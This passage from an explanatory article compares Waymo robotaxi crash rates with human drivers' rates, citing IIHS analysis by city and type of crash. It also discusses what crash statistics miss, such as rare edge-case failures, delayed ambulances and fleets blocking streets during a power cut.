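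The raw numbers are not comparable, because companies had to report even minor scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers never report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* says they started with 736 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024, and that 22% met this standard. Sixty-four of those involved Waymo cars driving without a human, over about 50 million miles.

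Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% lower rate, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 61% to 76% due to chance alone. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

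Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but IIHS cautions that the sample there was small. The human rate is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat.

Waymo itself has recently made a stronger claim, reported as 95% fewer serious-injury crashes by Head Topics and 94% fewer by Entrepreneur, compared with human drivers in the places where its cars operate. Serious crashes are rare, so the percentage depends on very few events. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 per million miles, which is between Waymo's human benchmarks for Phoenix and San Francisco, human drivers would have about 54 such crashes in 271 million miles, and a 95% reduction would leave about three.

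### What a crash rate leaves out

A fleet can crash less often than people and still handle unusual situations badly, because most crashes happen in ordinary driving. A car that never gets tired, drunk or distracted avoids many of them. Suppose the car also fails every time it meets a certain unusual situation, which happens once in a million miles, and one failure in 50 causes a crash. This would add 0.02 crashes per million miles to Waymo's 1.28, an increase of less than 2%. But a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter would fail 50 times each quarter.

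Several of the failures described here did not add to the crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault it fixed in November 2025 or from the closed freeway lanes. A patient may die because an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late, but crash data would not include that death. The IIHS data also end in 2024, so the only Waymo failures in the table that these data include are the collisions with the towed pickup.

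Human drivers also fail in unusual situations. Five of them passed the school bus in Austin on the same January morning that the Waymo car did. Before it decided on the 2025 recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses, but the company didn't include those rates in the filing. A fair comparison would need the number of buses each group encountered and the number it passed illegally.

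An opinion article on the urban transport site Streetsblog proposes that regulators also test what a car does when ordinary rules stop applying. The manufacturer would have to show that the car recognises such a situation, takes a safe default action, and lets authorised people intervene. This would address much of what crash rates don't measure. But the tests would have to include many cars at once. Stopping is often the safest default for one car, yet when dozens of cars stopped during the power cut in San Francisco, they blocked the streets.
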